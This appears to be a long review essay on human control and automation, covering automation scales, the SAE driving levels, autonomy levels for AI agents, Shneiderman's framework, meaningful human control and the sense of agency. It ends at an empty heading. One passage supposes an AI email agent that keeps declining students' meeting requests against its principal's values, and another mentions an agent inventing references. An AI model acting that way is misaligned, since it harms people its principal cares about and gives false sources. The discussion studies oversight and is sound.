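# Human control and automation: whether they conflict, and how people experience control of highly automated systems

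## What automation and control mean, and the scales that rank them

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person did or could do. Examples include aircraft autopilots, washing machines, spam filters and AI software that writes programs on request. People often assume that the more a machine does by itself, the less control its user has. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines control and measures the amount of automation.

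It is hard to say who controls the heating in a house with a simple thermostat, because "controlling the heating" covers four different jobs: choosing a goal, choosing a plan for reaching it (when to heat, and for how long), carrying out the plan, and stopping the heating. The resident chooses the goal by turning the dial to 20 degrees, and can stop the heating at any time, but may not touch the dial again for months. The thermostat carries out the plan by switching the boiler on when the room cools to, say, 19.5 degrees and off when it reaches 20.5. An engineer at the factory chose that plan, if a fixed switching rule counts as one. The machine performs nearly all the operations, yet the house ends up at the temperature the resident wanted.

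### Having control and feeling in control

Writers define automation differently. The Britannica definition, quoted in *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019), also includes tasks that would be impossible without machines. It separates automation from mechanisation, which only replaces human labour. A power drill is mechanisation because it replaces muscle, whereas a thermostat and boiler count as automation because together they regulate themselves, even without a computer. What counts as automation also changes over time. Janssen and colleagues reviewed fifty years of one journal and found about 25 papers from the 1970s and 1980s on automated psychological tests. Many of these tests were simply pen-and-paper tests moved onto a computer, and hardly anyone would now call an online questionnaire automation.

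The thermostat's owner exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. Her task is very easy, but engineers developed the idea for harder ones, such as controlling teleoperators, which are machines with arms and sensors that a person operates from a distance. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe a computer-controlled teleoperator named SUPERMAN. The human operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and supervised the machine as it carried out the well-defined subtasks.

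Actual control of a system means having the authority, information, time and skill to change what it does. A person who lacks any of these cannot change much in practice. It has become harder to assume that users have the skill. Janssen and colleagues found that a growing share of research concerns nonprofessional users, who often have no training on the system and know little about its limits.

Perceived control is a person's feeling or belief that they can determine what a system does. It usually accompanies actual control. When a driver using cruise control taps the brake and the car slows, she has control and feels it. But people can also have control without feeling it. A resident with slow underfloor heating might turn up the thermostat, notice no change for two hours and conclude that the dial does nothing. The opposite mistake, feeling in control without being so, is more dangerous.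 A driver who reads her messages while her car steers itself along a motorway may be sure that she could grab the wheel if anything went wrong. She has the authority and skill to do so, but because she is looking at her phone, she lacks the information and probably the time.

That leaves people who lack control and know it, such as a passenger in a car with no driving controls. These cars are becoming easier to build in the United States, where the road-safety regulator is dropping its requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). The passenger knows she can't control how the car brakes, though she may have chosen where it is going.

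### Ten levels on one ladder

Engineers have mostly left the feeling of control to psychologists and tried to rank the automation itself. A level of automation is a step on a scale that ranks how much of a task the machine does. The scale that most later work starts from comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of how people and computers might work undersea vehicles from a distance. No robot of the time could do a one-off job on the seabed alone, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Their ladder has ten rungs. In the condensed wording that later became standard, it runs roughly as follows:

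1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
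8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, "ignoring the human".

The steps differ in kind. Up to level 4 the computer only advises. If the operator does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6. From levels 7 to 9 the machine does the same amount of work, and the only thing that changes is what the person finds out, which is one part of actual control. The scale also doesn't specify whether anyone can interrupt an action once it has started. Two systems could both be at level 7, one with a stop button and one without, and most people would think this mattered more to the user than the difference between levels 7 and 8.

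The thermostat is awkward to place. On the question of when to heat it belongs at about level 8, since the boiler lights without any announcement but the resident can always look at the display. On the question of how warm the house should be it belongs at level 1. One number cannot express both. (Critics have a more basic complaint, that a single ladder from human to computer assumes the trade-off between automation and control that it ought to test.)

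### Four stages, each with its own score

Sheridan himself helped to make the single scale more flexible. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because they held that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. They split a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

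When someone drives across a city with a navigation app on her phone, the gathering stage is highly automated. The phone collects its own position and traffic reports from thousands of other phones, which she could not do herself. Analysis is just as automated, because the app turns the data into predicted journey times. At the deciding stage, the app displays three routes and highlights one, and she picks. This is level 3 or 4 on the older ladder. Acting is entirely manual, since she steers, brakes and changes lanes herself and can ignore an instruction she dislikes.

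Even this is slightly oversimplified. When she drives straight on, the app works out a new route and announces it without waiting for her approval, so for that moment route choice rises to about level 7, while steering stays at the same level as before.

If she instead drives with a paper map and old-fashioned cruise control, she watches the traffic, works out how fast it is safe to go and chooses the speed. The cruise control only holds that speed, so it needs to measure only the car's own speed. Automation is then low at the first three stages and high at the last, at least for the accelerator. Averaging the four stages would hide the difference between the two drives. She can ignore a bad suggestion from the app, with a longer journey at worst, but a bad cruise control speed continues until she notices and intervenes. Which stages are automated also affects how well people perform when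 the automation fails, an effect that has to be studied by experiment rather than settled by definition.

### Who watches the road

A different scale dominates for cars. SAE International, the automotive engineering body, first issued it in January 2014, and the current version dates from April 2021. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body.

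SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how a person and the system divide the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, managing speed, and watching the road and responding to what is there. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel, so a person can keep both decisions even at Level 5.

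| Level | Who steers and manages speed | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who must stay ready to drive |
| 4, high | System, under set conditions | System | System |
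| 5, full | System, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | System | System |

For the driver, the largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 she may look away, but she must respond when the system requests it and notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, that triggers no request. At Level 4 she may sleep. If a Level 4 motorway system reaches the end of the motorway and she does not wake, the car brings itself to a safe stop. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) explains that the chief purpose of the 2021 changes was to clarify the border between Levels 3 and 4, which readers of earlier versions had evidently found unclear.

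A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, so the same vehicle might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 parking. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more sophisticated system. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks free of obstacles. A Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to engineer. The levels are "nominal", meaning they label different divisions of labour, and there is no Level 2.5.

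More importantly for control, a level describes what the manufacturer intends the user and the system to do, not what they are actually doing. SAE International still counts a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep at the wheel as the "fallback-ready user". This is a reasonable definition, since otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver fell asleep. But it means that the level doesn't show how much control a person actually has, since the sleeping user has the authority to take over but nothing else she would need to do so.

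The levels also differ in what happens when a person wants to stop the automation. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must disengage immediately on request. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay, and it disengages only once someone is driving or the car has reached a safe state. The delay is justified because the person who presses the button may have been asleep a second earlier. But it makes pressing the button a request rather than a command, so a passenger who expects the system to disengage immediately overestimates her control.

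The standard almost entirely avoids the word "control", apart from narrow engineering phrases such as "vehicle motion control". It strongly discourages the everyday usage on the grounds that the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and that saying a driver lacks control may wrongly suggest that people have no authority left over the car. Instead, it lists who performs which part of the task.

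*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still treat the levels as a ranking, despite the explicit statement that they are not one. It also cites a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Advertising and product names surely contributed to that belief, so it would be unfair to blame the scale alone. Specialists also have trouble applying the scale. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at Level 1, whereas SAE International leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only momentarily.

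### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Several groups have proposed levels for agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show how the levels differ, the paper describes an agent with the same underlying model, tools and computer at every level, and a user who always asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

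As an operator (Level 1), the user does the planning. She decides to read reports first and look at data later. The agent offers search terms when she opens the browser, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her code as she types. It takes only actions that she has invoked or approved.

As a collaborator (Level 2), she receives a draft plan from the agent and edits it directly. In the example, she hands over the reading and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. She and the agent work in parallel on a shared document, and she can take over its work at any point if she sees it repeating the same searches or inventing references.

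A user in the consultant role (Level 3) has less control than the name suggests. The agent plans and works over long stretches, and asks her for her preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it, send it messages and ask it to redo a step, but she may be unable to take over or edit the output herself. If she wants to see the research questions before any data analysis begins, she tells the agent, and it revises the plan.

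An approver (Level 4) sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for her opinion of it. The agent involves her only when it cannot continue without her, for example when it needs a password or reaches an action she marked beforehand as requiring consent. It also picks the format of the final report and asks her to approve it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. It never asks her about its choice of data sets, which may matter far more to the conclusions.

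The observer (Level 5) chooses the goal, can read a log of what the agent does, and can shut everything down with an emergency switch. She can't give any other input. The resident with a thermostat is in much the same position and seldom minds, but heating a room to 20 degrees leaves little to interpret. A request like "help me understand the economic impact" could lead to many different reports, and the observer can't redirect the agent partway through to get a different one.

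Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that it is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let a much weaker one run unattended if the task is simple and well defined. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might process figures all day without supervision. It would have high autonomy but very little power to affect anything.

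Developers do seem able to choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, but measuring the two separately is harder. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as Level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then closer help, until the agent passes. The least help it needed determines its level. But a mediocre agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and be rated below Level 5, even though its user can only read a log and switch it off, so the rating would still depend on capability. SAE International avoids this problem by having manufacturers assign the level themselves, and accepts that no complete set of tests can verify what they declare.

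## Whether more automation must mean less human control

Most of these scales run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Reading them as measures of how much control the person has lost assumes that more automation means less human control. People hold at least three views about how the two are related.

Some people think that either a person controls a task or a machine does. The Next Web (2022) traces much of the popular narrative about AI to this belief. A milder view is that automation and human control are opposite ends of one spectrum. A designer can choose any point along it, but every step towards automation still reduces human control. Others regard them as separate dimensions, in which case a system can have a lot of both or little of either.

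A phone camera with autofocus illustrates how the three views differ. If automation and control exclude each other, the camera controls the focus and the photographer doesn't. If they are ends of a spectrum, she has given up some control over the picture but kept the rest, such as where to point the phone. If they are separate dimensions, autofocus alone doesn't determine how much control she has. A phone that lets her tap the face she wants in focus may give her more control over the picture than a manual lens would, particularly if she never learned to use one.

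### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gives the main defence of treating automation and human control as separate dimensions. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he objects to Sheridan and Verplank's ladder and to the SAE levels for cars because they suggest that designers can add automation only by reducing human control. He includes his own textbook among the works that repeated this mistake. SAE International avoids the word "control", so his objection applies more to how people read its levels than to the standard itself. He replaces the single scale with a square in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. He developed the argument into a book, *Human-Centered AI*, in 2022.

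The bottom right of the square, with high automation and low control, contains devices that must act faster than people can, such as airbags, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. Cycling, baking and playing the piano are at the top left, with low automation and high control. People do these things partly for the pleasure of getting better at them, which they would lose if a machine did them instead. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little automation or control. Systems at the top right have plenty of both, and Shneiderman's examples include lifts, dishwashers, thermostats and phone cameras. A person tells the machine what she wants, sees that it has received the request, and can often change her mind partway, for instance by stopping the dishwasher to add a plate.

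He doesn't think everything belongs at the top right. An automatic gearbox does a well-understood job and needs little from the driver. Tasks that are poorly understood, or that vary a lot from one occasion to the next, need more human control, and he regards designing for them as a research problem.

Shneiderman also warns designers against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His examples of excessive automation are the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the pilots' manual did not mention, and a Tesla involved in a fatal crash in 2016, after which US investigators criticised automation that companies introduce "because we can". Excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes, and his remedy is the interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action in dangerous conditions. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test. A jet's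 reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F (about 315°C).

Interlocks complicate his case a little, because they are automation that works by removing control. An interlock that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust in mid-air takes away an option she would almost never want. The loss is well justified, but she still has less control. His account of cars raises a similar problem. He gives the cars of 1980 modest automation and high human control, gives the self-driving cars of 2020 high automation and inadequate control, and sets a high level of both as a goal for 2040. By his own account, then, manufacturers have so far reduced human control as they added automation. He claims that engineers could avoid this with better design, and the cars they have built so far neither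 prove nor refute that.

### Four pain pumps

Shneiderman's most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which a patient recovering from surgery or with severe cancer pain decides when to take a dose of painkiller. He sketches four designs, one for each combination of low or high human control and low or high automation.

| Design | What the patient decides | What the machine decides |
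|---|---|---|
| Drip bag (low automation, low control) | Nothing | Nothing: it delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals |
| Automatic pump (high automation, low control) | Nothing | The size and timing of doses, from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Trigger pump (low automation, high control) | When to squeeze the trigger, and so the dosing, frequency and total amount, within limits | Whether to block a dose: it allows none for 6 to 10 minutes after the last, and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours |
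| Trigger pump with sensors and machine learning (high automation, high control) | When to ask for more | How large a dose is appropriate for this patient and disease, and whether to withhold it to prevent an overdose |

The lockout on the trigger pump is quite restrictive. A patient can receive about ten doses an hour with a six-minute lockout, or about six with a ten-minute lockout, however often she squeezes the trigger. The cap on the total dose may stop her sooner. If her pain returns three minutes after a dose, she has to wait, although Shneiderman counts this design as high in human control.

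The automatic pump has a different weakness. Its sensors can measure the state of her body but not how much pain she feels, which is what she most wants to change. She knows how much pain she feels, but she probably doesn't know how much morphine is safe for someone of her age with her illness. The fourth design combines the two kinds of knowledge, since she reports the pain by squeezing and the machine calculates the dose.

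But the patient loses a decision when she moves from the trigger pump to the fourth design. She used to determine the dose, within limits, by how often she squeezed, and now the machine sets the amount for her. She has less control if control is measured by the decisions she makes. Shneiderman places both pumps at the top of the square, so he must mean control over something else, presumably her pain. It would take a clinical trial to find out whether the fourth pump gives her more control over her pain, and his four designs are only sketches.

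The fourth design also includes a hospital control centre, where staff monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records. This gives the hospital more control, which the patient may or may not want, but a single axis for "human control" doesn't separate the hospital's control from the patient's.

### Doing the task or getting the result

If controlling a task means performing the actions in it, a person loses some control whenever a machine takes over one of her actions. More automation then means less human control by definition, and no automated device, such as a pump or a camera, could be a counterexample. Defined this way, the trade-off is not very informative. The definition implies that a homeowner would gain control of her heating by removing the thermostat and getting up at night to switch the boiler on and off.

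If control means being able to get the outcome one wants, whether automation reduces it is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between devices. A researcher could ask people to take particular pictures with the same phone, first with autofocus on and then with it off, and count how many they manage to take. People would presumably do much better with autofocus on ordinary snapshots. But Shneiderman notes that it sometimes focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person standing behind it. Whether the photographer gets the picture would then depend on whether she knows that she can tap the screen to correct the focus.

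Control requires more than getting the right result. If a taxi driver ignores his passenger and happens to stop at the right address, she gets what she wanted but has no control over where she goes. To have control, she must be able to get to a different address by asking for it. A test of control would therefore need to vary what people want, include unusual requests, and check whether the outcomes change to match. Automation that handled common requests well and rare ones badly could satisfy more users while reducing their control.

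Shneiderman moves between the two meanings of control. He puts anti-lock brakes at the bottom right of the square, among devices that leave no time for human intervention, but later includes them in his examples of high automation with high control. Both placements make sense, because a driver can't direct how the brakes rapidly release and reapply, but the system helps her keep the car's grip on a slippery road, which is what she was trying to do.

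An airbag is a harder case, because its owner doesn't start the process. Nobody can decide during a crash whether to inflate it, but the automation hasn't taken away any control the owner used to have, because nobody could have inflated it by hand. People exercise control before and after the event. Engineers choose which impacts should set off the airbag, test it, and refine the design as they learn how it performs in use. The owner can do little more than choose which car to buy.

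These questions are hard to settle partly because there is no agreed way to measure human control or automation. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks. Without them, even sympathetic readers can classify the same device differently. He cites surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, reviewed his book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) and treated surgery with the da Vinci robot as a task for high human control and low automation.

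In his defence, he only needs to be able to rank systems by automation and by control to show that the two are separate quantities. If two phones have the same autofocus but only one lets the user tap to refocus, that phone gives the user more control with almost the same automation. Calling a whole car or pump "high" in both automation and control does require some kind of measure, which for now depends on the designer's judgement.

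Although automation and human control are separate dimensions, they aren't independent at every level. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, reviewed the book favorably. Its *Book Review* (2022) describes the framework's aim as seeking as much automation as possible while still enabling the highest level of human supervisory control. If designers have to watch for that limit, more automation must reduce human control beyond some point. Shneiderman's zone of excessive automation implies the same.

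### Tools, counterparts and teammates

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, think that Shneiderman starts from the wrong relationship between people and machines. A typewriter extends what its user does, and no writer feels that it is writing her book. They ask what would change if the typewriter produced its own text. The writer could edit the output until it suited her, but editing is a different kind of work from writing. In their view, people instruct, supervise or support advanced automation rather than act directly through it, and they experience it as a counterpart. Even adaptive cruise control, a fairly simple system, had some of this effect in a study they cite. Drivers found it supportive, but they experienced the car as separate from themselves and found less meaning in driving.

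They conclude that giving people control inherently conflicts with having automation that largely controls itself, and argue that human-centred design deals with this conflict merely by limiting the automation. They also complain that Shneiderman's framework leaves people mostly supervising, which people do badly.

The point about experience is persuasive, but driving or writing can feel different without the person losing power over the result. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl quote Pattie Maes, who debated Shneiderman about delegating tasks to software. She said that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface, because she wanted someone else to do it. They use the remark to support new ways of working with automation, but it also suggests a reply to them, since an owner who leaves her car at a garage still decides which repairs to pay for. How much control the author with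 the autonomous typewriter loses depends on whether she wanted to write the book herself or only to have it written. Wanting to write it herself would fit at the top left of Shneiderman's square, next to the piano.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for designing robots that work with people, based on the interdependence between them rather than on the two axes. Engineers usually split a job into tasks and assign each to a person or a machine. Johnson and colleagues object that this leaves out the coordination between people and machines, which is often the difficult part.

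Their definitions start with capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone or something needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot sent to fetch a can of soda needs to be able to find the fridge and recognise the can, and needs enough battery. It is dependent if it lacks any of these. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage such dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is "hard" if the job can't go ahead without it and "soft" if it only offers a chance to do the job better.

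Johnson and colleagues' example of a blind person with a guide dog shows why a scale of control is little use here. The dog makes up for her inability to see obstacles, but she now has to direct where it takes her. It would be odd to ask how far the pair has moved from human control towards dog control. A designer would do better to ask what each must know about the other, and how each can influence what the other does. Johnson and colleagues therefore require observability, predictability and directability, meaning that each party should be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it.

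Some researchers want robots to behave less like remotely operated tools and more like teammates. Shneiderman refers to their work when he denies that computers are "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (2020) he asks designers to describe AI as tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices instead. One of his reasons is that people are responsible for what their tools do, and calling a machine a teammate could obscure this.

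Some of the dispute is about words. Shneiderman wants systems to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, which is very close to what Johnson and colleagues require. Both approaches also allow a machine or animal to overrule a person sometimes. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to walk into traffic, and Shneiderman's interlocks do something similar for pilots. Taylor disagrees with Shneiderman's preference for tools because robots can do physical things that people can't, but her example is the da Vinci robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, so it seems to be one of the tele-operated devices he favours.

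Researchers still disagree about whether a machine should take the initiative and share in decisions, as Xu (2026) reports in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, accept AI systems as teammates but give people the leading role and the final decision. Xu (2026) describes AI as "tool + collaborator" on the same condition. This compromise leaves unclear what leadership involves when the machine works faster than its leader can follow. Its supporters also cannot assume that teams perform better. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone, although they did show gains in creating content.

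### Control when nobody is operating the system

Nobody operates an airbag during a crash, yet few people would call it out of control. The theory of meaningful human control offers an explanation. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), and it became a central theme of United Nations talks the next year. Many participants agreed that people should keep meaningful control but disagreed about what that meant.

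Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the causal chain, but lacks the information and options to influence the result meaningfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to leave the house, because his phobia makes the mechanism unresponsive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act.

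Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. This is the taxi passenger's test in a more general form: if the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. They take the structure from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a military system has to detect whether children are at a target. It tracks that fact if two conditionals hold:

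- if children were present, the system would register that they were;
- if children were not present, it would not register that they were.

A run of correct answers doesn't show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but did so by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that detected children perfectly would still fail the condition if it attacked them regardless of the commander's reasons for sparing them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this condition with classic engineering theories, which emphasise the causal link between a controller and a machine.

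The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible. People can exercise this control well before the event. A drunk driver may be unfit to make decisions when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Likewise, a pilot usually defers to the collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but he has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he should.

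Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon would then be outside meaningful human control, even though everyone had acted in good faith.

If both conditions hold, a system can be highly autonomous and still under human control. The scholar Mark Roorda proposed that an autonomous weapon could remain under control with no operator at the moment of attack, provided commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the action in space or time. But they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough, so the procedure alone would not satisfy tracing.

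People can also increase meaningful human control without changing the machine. If an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give such cars separate lanes. The driver's controls stay the same, but the car no longer meets situations in which it would fail to respond to the relevant reasons.

The theory doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, which is why she is to blame. The theory also doesn't guarantee the user much say, since the reasons a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators. An automated car that refuses to break the speed limit can satisfy both conditions while its passenger, late for a flight, has no say over its speed. Shneiderman is mainly concerned with what users can do, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the system responds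 to human reasons at all and whether some person is responsible for what it does.

### Four properties that designers can check

Two philosophical conditions are hard to build from, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated them into four properties and applied these to automated cars and a hypothetical hiring system. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to set questions. Software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. It was trained on interviews with current employees and on their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, but nobody explains the scores to the employer or the applicants.

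The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car can work, such as road types and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to work, because some possible uses are wrong, such as using a hammer as a weapon. For the hiring system, the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves would both help define the domain.

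People and AI must also have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes that it has control while the car's software treats her as having it. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software may each work with a different idea of "creativity". To find out what each party needs to know, the paper recommends coactive design. (Catholijn Jonker is an author of both papers, so the overlap is not a coincidence.)

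The third property can be written as an inequality:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Control requires time and tools as well as skill. A manager who approves a shortlist made by software without assessing any of the applicants has full authority over hiring but very little ability to exercise it. Her employer could correct this mismatch by giving her the time and information to judge applicants herself, or by holding someone else responsible.

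Finally, there must be explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. These links must work in both directions. Someone who decides to train the software on old performance reviews should realise at the time that she is making a moral choice, and an investigator who starts from a rejected applicant should be able to find that decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The hiring system they describe would have trouble meeting it, because even the employer doesn't know where the scores come from.

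### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

Liu and Xu define meaningful human control as a combination of human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. By including intervention, they partly reconnect control with operation, which the earlier theory had separated. For high-risk uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, they want a person to make the final decision, with AI only in support. A regulator can check that requirement more easily than whether a machine tracks reasons, but it fits badly with devices like airbags, which would be useless if they had to wait for a person. They note that the term has no universally accepted definition.

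In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) raises a difficulty with the tracking condition. To track reasons, a system has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them and act on the result, but the weighing may not single out one best action. For example, one job applicant may have more experience and another more original ideas, with neither better overall. Hiring software will still rank one of them first. If the employer's reasons favour neither applicant, it is unclear which reasons the ranking tracked, and a manager who has to justify it may have no reason to give. Kozlovski therefore sees a problem for tracing as well as for tracking. One possible reply is that the software should report the tie and leave the choice to a person, but it would first have to recognise the tie.

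AI agents raise a further problem because they take so many small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining requests. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved each action, but if she only reviewed overall patterns, she might notice harm too late.

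Each action may also look fine by itself. Over a week, the agent declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full slot or a request made at short notice. But students tend to ask at short notice, so it turns them away more often than it does journalists and established collaborators. The leader cares about mentoring and would object if she saw the pattern. Baum and colleagues describe this as tracking "proximal" reasons, which bear on a single action, but not "distal" ones, such as long-term plans, values and the duties of a role.

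Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. In Baum and colleagues' proposal, she puts most of her effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, and intervenes only in the cases the agenda specifies.

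The agenda works only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does, which is the tracking condition again. It also depends on what the leader thinks to include. Baum and colleagues don't expect her to list everything in advance, and rely on inspection to reveal the gaps. If she forgot to mention students, she would probably find out from the log, after the agent had turned several of them away.

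## How the feeling of control arises and how it is measured

The research-group leader might feel fully in control of her agent while it turns her students away, or feel shut out although her agenda is working. Psychologists mostly study such feelings through the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and, through it, an effect. This is only one component of perceived control, so the leader may well believe she could stop the agent at any time, yet have no sense of having written the emails it sends. Most of the theory comes from much smaller actions, such as pressing a button to produce a tone.

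### Predicting what one's own action will do

The comparator account began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods for testing artificial limbs, describes how it explains agency. For someone switching on a lamp, the steps are roughly these:

1. She intends to switch on the lamp.
2. Her brain sends a command to her arm and hand, and keeps a copy of the command.
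3. An internal model uses the copy to predict what she is about to sense, such as the pressure of the switch against her finger.
4. She moves, and her senses register what actually happens.
5. Her brain compares the prediction with the result. If they match, she feels that she did it. If they don't, the feeling weakens, and she may put the event down to someone or something else.

Experimenters can produce a mismatch on purpose. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews an experiment in which people moved a cursor with a joystick while the cursor veered away from the direction of their hand. Once the deviation passed 50 degrees, they attributed their own movements to another agent. People can also make the opposite error. Some felt that they had caused an outside event when it matched what they had predicted from their own action.

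The account works best for the body. A copy of the command to a person's arm contains information about where the arm will go, but not about the wiring between a light switch and a lamp. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* questions whether the account applies to any effect beyond the body. People can predict that a switch will light a lamp, but the prediction may come from experience with lamps rather than from the motor command. This matters for automation because almost everything the user cares about happens beyond her body.

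Researchers also disagree about what the brain compares the result with. Someone playing darts for the first time might aim at the bullseye, expect to miss, and hit it, so that the result matches her goal but not her prediction. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* argues that the sense of agency depends on the match with the goal, and that a simpler model can leave out the comparison with a prediction. If so, a machine that reached the user's goal in a way she could not have predicted might reduce her sense of agency only slightly.

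### Other cues to who did it

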